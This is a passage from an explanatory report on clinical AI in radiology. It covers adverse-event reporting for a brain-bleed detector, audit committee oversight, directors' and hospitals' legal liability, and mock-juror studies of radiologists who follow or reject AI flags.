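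Suppose several hospitals use a bleed detector on 5,000 patients who have a bleed, and it misses 6% of them, or 300. If radiologists catch 85% of those, 255 become near misses that the hospitals need not report to the FDA. Of the other 45 patients, perhaps 15 suffer serious harm. If staff connect the software with the harm in half of those cases, and report half of the ones they connect, they file about four reports for 300 misses.

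Another detector, used on the same number of patients, misses 12% of bleeds, or 600. If its users are half as likely to report the misses they recognise, it also produces about four reports. A regulator comparing the totals would see no difference between the products, though the second misses twice as many bleeds. The real proportions are unknown, and the number of scans each product has analysed is usually unknown too.

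Staff often have no reason to suspect the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, lists several reasons for poor reporting, including failure to connect an event with a device, not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting.

When the AI and the clinician miss the same disease, the miss may never be reported. A small bleed can heal without treatment, or the patient can go to another hospital or die at home without anyone looking at the first scan again. The case of the man who came back with a headache was noticed only because of the search of old records in the woman's case.

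Incident reports are more likely to cover failures that people can see, such as a scanner that stops or a glucose reading that makes no sense. They can still reveal a new kind of fault, and one well-documented case may be enough to justify a warning. To estimate an error rate, a hospital has to check a sample of scans whether or not anything went wrong. For example, radiologists could reread 500 randomly chosen unflagged scans without seeing the original radiology reports.

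### What would a shared register cost?

A shared register would collect reports of AI incidents from many hospitals, including incidents involving software that is not a medical device. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a patient safety programme that would include plans for a central repository of such incidents, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI relies on voluntary reports instead.

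Babic and colleagues would instead improve the FDA's existing system. They propose that makers send the agency an update every three months if they have significantly changed a product's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. Makers would also report on performance and check whether similar patients get similar results. The researchers also want an independent investigator to examine serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed. This would make the reports more reliable but could delay warnings. A short initial report followed by a full one would avoid much of that delay.

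Expert time would probably be the largest running cost. Wang, Lyell and colleagues describe expert review of safety reports as slow and costly, and tested software that could pick out the rare reports about machine learning. As a rough estimate, if a system with 180,000 reports a year added a question about AI that took 15 seconds to answer, staff would spend 750 hours a year on it. If 1% of the reports then needed two hours of expert review each, that would take another 3,600 hours, or about two full-time reviewers. A national system could afford this, but the estimate excludes the time hospitals would need to find out what the software did.

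Getting organisations to agree on a change can be harder than funding it. The VA shares its reporting system with the Department of Defense. In 2025 the VA's patient safety centre asked for AI to be added to the system's list of causes, but the two departments had not made a formal decision by the time the inspectors intervened.

Hospitals and makers will report less if they expect the register to be used as evidence in lawsuits, but other hospitals cannot learn about a faulty version from a register that hides product names. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the product, version and type of failure but withhold the identities of the hospital and patient. This would not satisfy makers who fear that a customer who diligently reports failures will make their product look dangerous.

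Counting how often hospitals use each product would partly answer that concern. Makers of cloud-based software can often automatically count the scans each version has analysed, so supplying a monthly total should take little effort. Including those totals in a register would at least allow reporting rates to be compared. Suppose one product has 20 reports from 200,000 scans and another has five from 10,000. The second has fewer reports but five times as many per scan, so it would be the better one to investigate first.

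## What should a board's audit committee check?

A hospital can't learn from incident reports how often its safeguards fail, so someone has to test them directly. Where AI is advisory only, the main safeguard is the clinician's review of its advice. The audit committee checks whether clinicians do this review in practice, whether the review works, and whether people independent of the department that wanted the tool have tested the review.

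### Evidence instead of reassurance

The investigation team asks why the 72-year-old woman's bleed was missed, and the quality committee asks whether patients with head injuries generally get safe care. The audit committee doesn't repeat either task. Under HFMA's handbook, which NHS Providers' *New HFMA NHS audit committee handbook following changes* calls the industry standard, it should make sure that a quality committee oversees clinical governance effectively and that the committees between them cover everything important. Worklist settings could easily be overlooked if the quality committee considers them an IT matter and the IT committee considers them a clinical one.

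The handbook distinguishes assurance, which rests on evidence, from reassurance, which is one person's word. If the head of radiology says that radiologists check every scan, that is reassurance. Internal auditors can provide assurance by comparing viewer logs with the signed reports, though the comparison can only show that someone opened the images.

It also describes three "lines of defence". Applied to a bleed detector, the first is the radiology managers who run the review, the second is an oversight body such as the AI committee, and the third is internal audit. An AI committee is useful but seldom fully independent. For example, *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, a sponsored article by Batchelder and Dale, says the committee at North Country Hospital in Vermont exists to make adoption safer and more useful. Internal auditors also lose their independence if they advised on the policy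 they are testing. They can't read a head CT, so they would need radiologists from outside the department for the clinical part of the audit.

HFMA's 2024 handbook mentions AI only as an area where the committee might want extra assurance. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for audit committees across the British public sector, suggests asking who is accountable for AI inside other companies' products and whether the organisation is managing the risk of overreliance. Merron (2026), a health minister, said in *NHS*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the government expects local organisations to monitor AI after installation, so NHS boards can't leave these questions to the government.

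American hospitals differ in how they divide this work among committees. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) recommends an AI governance council that reports to an existing board committee, typically finance or audit. Federal guidance from 2023 recommends including quality of care in a compliance programme, according to C&M Health Law's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). This gives a compliance committee reason to look at clinical AI too.

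### What the committee should ask to see

| Evidence | What would be a warning |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI tools, with owners and approved uses | A tool in use that is not on the list |
| Incidents and near misses | The same kind of miss again, or no reports at all from a busy tool |
| Override rates, with reasons | A sudden change, or wide differences between clinicians |
| Time spent on review | Reports signed faster than anyone could read the images |
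| Results by patient group | More misses in one group, or a group too small to judge |
| Model changes | An update that went live without a local test |
| Overdue actions | A known risk that patients still face |

The inventory of AI tools comes first because nobody can monitor a tool they don't know about. The National Audit Office warns that suppliers now build AI into ordinary software and that users don't always notice. A list compiled from departments' answers will therefore have gaps. An auditor could compare the list with the hospital's contracts and with the programs that send results to the image archive.

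An override log that records only button clicks will undercount overrides if radiologists can disagree with the software by writing a different report. Comparing the AI's output with the signed report is more reliable. HIT Consultant reported that Black Book, a market research firm, advised hospitals to pay for a model registry and override logs, and to write audit rights into their contracts. Without those rights, a hospital may find that the developer holds the evidence and doesn't have to share it.

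Overdue actions deserve more attention than they usually get, because patients remain at risk until someone completes them. In the woman's hospital, sending the software thinner slices would prevent about 0.9 missed bleeds a year, so a six-month delay would lead to about half a missed bleed on average.

### When is an override rate too low or too high?

A very high or very low rate of radiologists rejecting the software's flags needs investigation, and the expected rate depends on how often its flags are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the software correctly flagged 94 bleeds and wrongly flagged 59 clear scans. A radiologist who judged every flag correctly would reject 59 of the 153, or 39%.

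If radiologists rejected only 5% of the flags, or about eight, they must have accepted at least 51 false alarms. If they rejected 70%, or about 107, they must have dismissed at least 48 real bleeds. Either result could have an innocent explanation. A low rejection rate may follow an update that removed most of the false alarms. A high one may mean that a new scanner is causing the software to flag scans wrongly, and radiologists are right to reject the flags.

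A 39% rejection rate doesn't show that radiologists judged the flags well either. The rate would be the same if they had rejected 30 real bleeds and 29 false alarms. To find out whether their decisions were right, someone has to reread a sample of both accepted and rejected flags.

The committee also needs the override rate for unflagged scans, where an override means that the radiologist found a bleed the software missed. Radiologists at the woman's hospital found 12 such bleeds in a year. If that number fell to two with no change in the software or the patients, the radiologists would probably be searching unflagged scans less carefully.

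An average can also hide wide differences between radiologists, like those Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found. Giving the same test scans to radiologists who reject many flags and to those who reject few would help show which group is making the mistakes. The committee shouldn't set a target rate, because radiologists could meet it without reading any scan more carefully.

### What a clean sample of 300 proves

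Suppose auditors draw 300 scans at random from the 3,500 that the software left unflagged last year. Radiologists from another hospital reread them without seeing the original reports and find no missed bleeds. At five minutes a scan, the rereading takes 25 hours.

If auditors check 300 random cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, here 3/300, or 1%.

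One per cent of 3,500 scans is still 35 missed bleeds a year. The hospital knows of two patients whose bleeds both the software and the radiologist missed, the woman and the man who came back with a headache. A random sample of 300 scans would have had about an 84% chance of including neither.

For rarer diseases, a clean sample is even weaker evidence. If one scan in 1,000 shows a disease, about 74% of random 300-scan samples will include no case of it, so even a hospital that missed every case would usually get a clean sample. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of cases, the hospital would need to check about 300 cases and find no misses. Finding that many by random sampling would take around 300,000 scans.

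A much more efficient method is to identify patients who turned out to have the disease, using later scans, operations and deaths, and then check the software's result and the radiologist's report for their first scan. The woman's hospital had 40 known thin subdural bleeds in a year and could review them all. This method misses anyone whose disease was never found, so it can't entirely replace the random sample.

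A sample of 300 is better suited to testing whether staff follow the procedure. If the policy requires radiologists to record a first reading before the AI's mark appears, the committee can check every sampled case for compliance, however rare the disease. If all 300 comply, the committee has good evidence that staff break the rule less than 1% of the time.

### Options after a serious case

The audit committee can't normally switch the software off, because HFMA's handbook gives the committee no executive responsibilities. It can advise the board, investigate matters within its remit and commission an independent review. In an emergency, the senior radiologist on duty should already have stopped the tool.

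**The hospital could suspend the tool or narrow its use.** Suspension makes sense if nobody knows why the software failed or if its performance has fallen below the hospital's minimum. But the software flagged 186 of the 200 bleeds at the woman's hospital, and without it such patients would lose their place at the front of the queue. If the "no bleed suspected" message seems to reassure radiologists too much, the hospital could remove that message and keep the flags.

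The committee could order a look-back, in which the hospital rereads earlier scans that the same fault may have affected, going back to the date when it began sending thick slices. The hospital could start with unflagged patients on blood thinners, whose scans would take about 58 hours to reread for each year covered. The case for a look-back is stronger with slow diseases, because a missed lung cancer may still be treatable a year later, whereas most patients with a missed head bleed will have recovered or returned by then.

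An outside review is worth paying for when the hospital and the developer disagree about what caused an incident, or when everyone at the hospital who understands the tool also helped approve it.

**Is the accepted risk on record?** HFMA's handbook recognises that managers may reasonably leave a problem alone if fixing it would cost more than it is worth. The committee then decides whether it agrees with them. Even with thinner slices, the software and the radiologists would together miss about 1.2 bleeds a year, while a second reading of every unflagged scan would take 292 hours. A board could defend either accepting those misses or requiring the second reading. If it accepts them, the record should state who accepted the risk, how many missed bleeds they expected, when they will review the decision and what would make them reopen it sooner.

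The National Audit Office's guide suggests asking how an organisation will decide to stop, scale up or redesign an AI pilot. That is also a good question about tools in routine use, and it is much easier to answer before anyone has been hurt. The guide gives no example of a board reviewing a harmful case that involved AI. The VA inspectors' review of chatbots is a partial substitute, but it examined a whole health system's safeguards, not a board's response to an injury. Legal privilege may keep some American board reviews out of public view.

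### Can directors be personally liable for poor oversight?

The main American law on board oversight comes from Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. Its leading case involved Caremark International, a health care company. When prosecutors charged Caremark in 1994 over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Allen (1996), the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved a modest settlement because the claims were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate information and reporting system.

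Later rulings, summarised in *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, 2022), let shareholders claim either that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or that they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first kind. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream. The company had sanitation manuals and outside testing, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, a case summary. But the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for receiving food-safety reports, and its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed without deciding whether the directors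 were liable. The case went to trial in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony had raised doubts about the reporting system.

A hospital company could end up in a similar position if it had an authorised bleed detector, a written policy and an AI committee, but no system for telling the board about patient harm. The second kind of claim would fit better if the board had deliberately ignored repeated warnings about missed bleeds. Executives can face claims too. In a 2025 case about FDA compliance, the court let claims proceed against a chief executive and a chief scientific officer who had allegedly failed to tell the board about known problems, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

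These claims still usually fail. In August 2026 the Delaware court dismissed one against Boeing's directors and officers, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026). Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that frequent reports of serious risks don't by themselves prove bad faith. Directors therefore have little reason to avoid such reports and good reason to record their responses. One missed bleed would fall far short of the standard, and any damages would normally go to the company, not the patient.

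### Non-profit and public hospitals

Most American hospitals are non-profit or public, so they have no shareholders to bring such a claim. Mondaq's *New Judicial Evaluation of Caremark Standard*, an older article, found no leading decision that conclusively applied the bad-faith standard to a non-profit board. Foley & Lardner's *Health Care Provider Director and Officer Liability* suggests that bondholders could try a similar claim, and that state attorneys general, who oversee charities, might be able to as well.

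Regulators may also expect boards to do more than avoid bad faith. Under federal guidance from 2015, health care boards should act reasonably to ensure that an adequate reporting system exists, according to JD Supra's *HHS OIG Issues Guidance to Healthcare Boards*. A non-profit board that received no information about its hospital's diagnostic AI would struggle to meet that standard, whether or not anyone could sue its members.

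The duties of trustees at American public hospitals come mainly from the laws that govern the hospital, which vary by state and may limit personal liability. Like those hospitals, NHS trusts have no shareholders. NHS England oversees them, and the Care Quality Commission, England's care inspectorate, assesses whether they are "well-led". An NHS board that never tested its advisory-only rule is more likely to face criticism from a regulator than a claim like the one against Caremark's directors.

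## When are the clinician and the hospital liable?

An injured patient usually sues the clinician, the hospital or both. The case of the 72-year-old woman is hard because the radiologist can blame the message that read "no bleed suspected", and the hospital can blame the radiologist, who signed the report.

### What the patient has to prove

In the United States, a negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the patient harm. The patient must show that each element is more likely than not.

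The radiologist owed the woman a duty, and her difficulty speaking counts as damage. Whether the radiologist breached that duty depends on the standard of care. Most states compare a doctor with competent doctors in the same specialty nationwide, according to Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*. Expert witnesses would tell the court what a competent radiologist should have seen. In the hospital's own test, eight of the ten radiologists who read the scan without the AI's message found the bleed. That result helps the woman if privilege doesn't keep it out of court, but it doesn't prove breach, because a competent radiologist can miss something that most colleagues would see.

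Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose 60 of 100 patients like her recover normal speech if surgeons operate promptly, but only 35 of 100 do after a delay like hers. After the delay, 65 have lasting speech difficulty, and 40 of those would have had it anyway. The delay accounts for the other 25, or 38% of the 65, so she can't show that it probably caused her injury. She would need evidence that the delay more than doubled her risk, from 40% to over 80%. Some states soften this all-or-nothing rule by allowing compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

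The man whose scan the worklist software did not flag would find it even harder to prove causation. The software added 17 minutes to his wait, and few experts could say that those minutes probably changed his outcome.

### When the AI is right or wrong

| | The radiologist follows the AI | The radiologist rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Both find the bleed. There is no harm and no claim. | The AI flags a bleed, but the radiologist reports a normal scan. The radiologist is liable if a competent colleague would have reported the bleed. |
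| **The AI is wrong** | Both miss the bleed. The radiologist is liable if a competent colleague would have found it without a flag. | The AI misses the bleed, but the radiologist finds it. There is no harm and no claim. |

Doctors can also injure a patient by acting on an incorrect AI flag, for example if they stop a blood thinner and a clot forms. When a patient is harmed, the court asks what a competent radiologist would have done. The AI's answer is evidence on that question but doesn't decide it.

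Price, Gerke and Cohen analysed such combinations in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and their 2024 chapter illustrates them with a choice between two migraine drugs. One is the standard treatment. The other may work much better but has potentially severe side effects, and doctors don't normally use it for migraine. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended the other one. A doctor who prescribes the unusual drug and harms the patient is probably liable, even if the AI recommended it.

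Doctors therefore have a legal reason to follow the AI only when it confirms what they would have done anyway. Sara Gerke, one of the three lawyers, told Medical Economics in October 2025 that using AI "as a confirmatory tool" was the safest course for now. This is sound legal advice, but it gives up much of the benefit of an AI whose recommendations are better than usual practice.

Courts could start to accept an AI's recommendation as a defence for a doctor who departed from standard care. They could also start to hold doctors liable for rejecting good AI advice. HealthExec reported that Price and colleagues expected the defence to come well before the liability. One reason is that many states protect a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession. That rule would protect both early and late adopters of AI.

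The drug example fits diagnosis imperfectly. A doctor choosing a drug knows the standard treatment in advance, but a radiologist doesn't know whether a scan shows a bleed. The standard of care is a competent reading, and a flag can change what that reading requires, because a careful radiologist would look again at a spot the software had marked. A radiologist who ignores a correct flag is therefore probably at greater legal risk than the doctor who sticks to the standard drug.

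### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

A doctor could breach the standard of care by failing to use AI once competent doctors in the same field normally use it. The *Research Handbook* chapter predicts that AI use will become normal at different times for different uses. Courts would be influenced by FDA authorisation, guidelines and the views of professional societies, but they would mainly look at what competent doctors do in practice.

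American courts occasionally require more care than is customary in the profession. In Helling v. Carey (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although specialists didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was inexpensive and harmless, and the disease could blind her. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, but a patient's lawyer could make the same argument about inexpensive software that detects bleeds.

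English law similarly balances professional practice against the court's own judgement. Under Bolam (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In that case, a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy without muscle relaxants or restraint, and the defendants won because responsible doctors disagreed about both precautions. Bolitho (1997) added that the accepted practice must be logically defensible, so a court can reject a practice that experts support, including a failure to use available diagnostic technology.

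Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that accuracy alone can't create a duty to use AI under these tests. The tool should also have regulatory approval and endorsement by a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and the doctor should have enough information to understand its limits. If all these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool should have to explain why. A good explanation might be that the patient falls outside the group on which the developer tested it, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

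Berz argues, in part, that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. This is persuasive for an experienced neuroradiologist and much less so for a trainee reading head CTs alone at night. Berz also thinks clinicians can have a duty to follow a particular result only if it comes with an explanation they can question. That is more debatable. Doctors sensibly rely on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because laboratories have shown that the tests work. A court could take the same view of an AI with a long record of accurate results on similar patients.

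Following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable in England, but the doctor would still have to consider conflicting evidence. For example, if a patient on a blood thinner becomes confused after a fall, an AI result showing nothing wrong would be a poor reason to stop investigating.

### The hospital's liability for staff and for its own mistakes

An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability. An NHS patient in England would therefore normally sue the trust. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes a claim against the hospital harder but often still possible. The patient can argue that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this. The woman didn't choose her radiologist, who could have been working from home for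 an outside company, and she had little reason to doubt that the hospital was providing the reading.

A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, as *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) established in Illinois. A doctor put Dorrence Darling's broken leg in a cast that was too tight, and surgeons later had to amputate below the knee. The jury awarded $150,000 against the hospital, which owed $110,000 after deducting the doctor's $40,000 pretrial settlement. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the judgment because the jury could blame the hospital for inadequate nursing checks on the leg and for not requiring a second doctor's opinion.

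Pennsylvania's Supreme Court defined the hospital's duties in Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991). A hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe facilities and equipment, select and retain competent doctors, oversee patient care, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem. Not every state accepts this theory, but the duties give a patient's lawyer a natural list of questions about an AI tool:

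- Did the hospital choose a suitable product and set it up properly?
- Did it train staff to understand a missing flag?
- Did it monitor how often the software and the radiologists were wrong?
- Did it enforce its own rules?

On the first question, the woman's hospital has a reasonable defence. It bought software with a sensitivity of 94%, and the developer's instructions allowed the thick slices it sent. Its monitoring is harder to defend, because her lawyer could argue that a monthly review of near misses would have revealed the problem with thin bleeds before she fell. The hospital could then have switched to thinner slices, which would have allowed the software to flag her scan. Radiologists accept most flags, so the change would probably have led to a correct report.

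It is uncertain how much checking the law requires. The *Research Handbook* chapter suggests treating the purchase of an AI a little like the appointment of a doctor, with a review of its record at the start and regularly afterwards. It considers it unlikely that the law will impose a duty to supervise every AI recommendation as it happens. It also discusses Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital, a New Mexico case about jaw implants, in which an appeals court doubted that a hospital should have to repeat the FDA's work with far less data. That is a fair objection to requiring a small hospital to validate a bleed detector alone, but a weak reason for a hospital not to read its own incident reports.

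Courts also compare a hospital with its peers. In the 2024 survey of American hospitals, 71% of those using predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy. As that share grows, a hospital that never tests its tools will be harder to defend.

### An advisory-only policy as evidence

An advisory-only policy helps a hospital show that it anticipated errors and put a safeguard in place. It also makes clear to staff that they must still read an image when the software flags nothing. If the hospital trains staff to follow this rule and regularly checks that they do, it has a strong defence against a claim about its own management when one radiologist breaks the rule.

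The policy does much less to protect the hospital from paying for the radiologist's mistake. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is still vicariously liable when responsibility moves from the software to the person who signs the report.

The patient can also use the policy against the hospital. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, the Darlings argued that licensing regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own policies and bylaws defined its duty, according to Quimbee's case summary. The court let the jury consider these documents as evidence of what care was feasible, but didn't treat them as conclusive. If a hospital's policy requires radiologists to record a first reading before the AI's mark appears, and the logs show that they do so in only 60% of cases, the patient's lawyer will show the jury both the policy and the logs. A staffing schedule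 that gave radiologists no time for the careful review the policy requires could be even harder to defend.

A hospital is therefore safer with a short policy that it can prove it follows than with an ambitious one that staff ignore. A vague policy is harder to break, but it would be bad for patients and probably for the hospital too, because under Thompson the lack of an adequate policy can itself be negligent.

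Missing records can also hurt the defence, and Berz discusses two English cases that show when. In Keefe, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the employee's evidence about noise. In Shawe-Lincoln, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant, because the defendant had no duty to keep it. By the same reasoning, deleting an AI result would hurt a hospital's defence most if a law, contract or policy had required the hospital to keep it. The EU AI Act's logging rules will strengthen such arguments in Europe once they apply to medical devices.

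### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have used invented cases to test how jurors might react to an AI's opinion. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published one such experiment in NEJM AI in June 2025. The 1,334 participants were US adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). Of these, 652 considered a missed brain bleed, and 682 considered a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death.

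The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first didn't mention AI. The AI had also missed the abnormality in the second version and had found it in the third. The fourth and fifth repeated the second and third but added the AI's error rate.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that, for the brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. For the lung cancer, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, again more than when the AI had missed it. If the five brain-bleed groups were of similar size, each had about 130 people. The gap between 56% and 72.9% is then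 unlikely to be chance, but the one between 56% and 50% could easily be. Participants were considerably more likely to side with the patient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, and the AI's agreement by itself gave the radiologist little protection.

Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong), only about a third sided with the patient. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if a tool that is rarely wrong when it calls a scan clear had missed it. Participants who were told an error rate were also more lenient towards radiologists who had contradicted a correct flag. Bernstein thinks people who aren't told error rates tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

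The two sides could therefore argue at trial over which error rate to use. The woman's hospital could tell jurors that only 14 of the 3,500 scans its software left unflagged in a year, or 0.4%, showed a bleed. Her lawyer could reply that the software missed a quarter of thin subdural bleeds, the kind she had. Both figures are correct, but the lawyer's is more relevant to whether the hospital should have relied on the tool for patients like her.

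### Does reading the scan twice protect the radiologist?

In a study published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested a change in workflow. In the study's case, a 50-year-old patient arrives with signs of a stroke and needs a CT scan to exclude a bleed before doctors give a clot-dissolving drug. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The drug worsens the bleeding and causes irreversible brain damage.

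In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already available. In the other, they read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The 282 participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the results by group:

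| Radiologist's reading | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, with the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| Before and after the AI's flag | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the figures is about 41%. With two readings, the share siding with the patient returned to roughly its level in the earlier experiment without AI.

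In the second version, the radiologist both formed an independent opinion and spent more effort on the scan, so the study can't show which of these changes impressed participants. It also didn't test the woman's situation, in which the AI missed the bleed.

A hospital could reasonably adopt double reading partly for legal protection, but it should say so, because the patient in the experiment suffered the same injury with or without double reading. The hospital would have a better chance of finding a bleed if a second radiologist read every scan on which the first had rejected the AI's flag.

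### Do jurors forgive doctors who follow AI?

In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave about 2,000 people versions of a treatment decision like the migraine example, all of which ended in injury. Participants generally found it reasonable to follow an AI that wrongly recommended non-standard care, according to the *Research Handbook* chapter, although existing law would probably hold the doctor liable. They had mixed views of doctors who rejected such advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* quotes the researchers as calling the jury pool "surprisingly favorable" to AI in medicine.

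The experiments' findings are compatible. Lay people seem to give the AI's opinion considerable weight, which helps a doctor who followed it and hurts one who rejected a correct finding. When the AI flags an abnormality, a legally cautious radiologist will therefore lean towards accepting the flag. When it recommends an unusual treatment, the legal pressures conflict, because jurors may forgive the doctor for following the AI but expert witnesses may testify that no competent doctor would have done so.

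*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined how people would react to the hospital rather than the doctor. In the first experiment, with 299 mostly British participants, the average rating of the hospital's responsibility was 5.80 when AI had acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor and AI had worked together, and 4.67 when a doctor had acted alone. Intentions to complain and to take legal action followed the same order.

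The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three ways for doctors to work with AI. Higher ratings mean more responsibility or a greater likelihood of acting.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Doctor and AI, "autonomous" | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Doctor and AI, "sequential" | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
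| Doctor and AI, "interactive" | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Adding a doctor didn't reliably reduce blame. Only interactive collaboration between the doctor and the AI led to significantly lower ratings than AI alone, and only for responsibility and complaints. Its effect on legal action wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.068). A hospital that uses AI only for advice can't assume that a doctor's final signature will satisfy patients, but the results give it some reason to have doctors work through cases with the AI.

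### More scans to stay out of court

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have reason to go along with the AI, since contradicting it and being wrong would count against them. If radiologists expect jurors to punish disagreement, they may practise defensive medicine, ordering tests mainly to avoid being sued. Patients then bear the anxiety and inconvenience.

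Clinicians feared lawsuits before AI. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named this fear as a source of stress. The article also reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. These records help investigators, but they also include every AI flag that a radiologist rejected.

Some of the extra tests would be good care. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the software raised 59 false alarms and correctly flagged 94 bleeds. Suppose a radiologist would dismiss all 59 false alarms and five of the real bleeds. Repeating the scan in all 64 cases would mean about 13 scans for each dismissed bleed, which many doctors would consider worthwhile. If the radiologist dismissed only one real bleed, finding it would take 60 scans. The hospital can estimate these numbers from its own records, and they are a better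 guide to when to repeat a scan than fear of a jury.

### How far can mock trials predict real ones?

Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts, follow a judge's instructions and deliberate together. Real jurors may also look at the scan, which could hurt the radiologist's defense. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to lay people. An AI's mark on the image would make the miss similarly hard to excuse.

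Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments still matter for those claims because lawyers and insurers negotiate with an eye to how a jury might react. At trial, the patient would also have to prove causation, which the mock jurors barely had to consider, so a 17-point difference between groups of them doesn't mean that patients would win 17 percentage points more trials.

### Few AI cases have reached the courts

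In 2024, Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote that no court had directly addressed liability for health care AI. Richard Anderson, who runs The Doctors Company, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). In November, Bettelheim reported that experts still knew of few precedents. The closest cases concern other matters. Two stroke patients sued over the TruDi system, which had been used in their surgery, and Sampson v. HeartWise, about heart-screening software, matters mostly for developers.

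The delay isn't unusual. Berlin found that the first lawsuit over ultrasound in Cook County, Illinois, came more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The gap was eight years for CT and four for MRI. The FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI in 2018, so the time since then is already longer than the gap for MRI but not the one for ultrasound.

Ordinary missed diagnoses are common in court and shouldn't count as AI cases just because the hospital used AI. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error. Some recent claims may have involved software that nobody mentioned. If the woman settled her claim, the insurer might well record it as a missed bleed and leave out the AI.

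## When is the developer liable, and should the rules change?

If the 72-year-old woman's lawyer learns that software also missed her bleed, the developer becomes another possible defendant. There is a good argument for making the developer pay, because it could correct the fault for every hospital at once. But an advisory tool leaves the decision to someone else, which gives the developer several defences in the United States.

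### What the woman could claim

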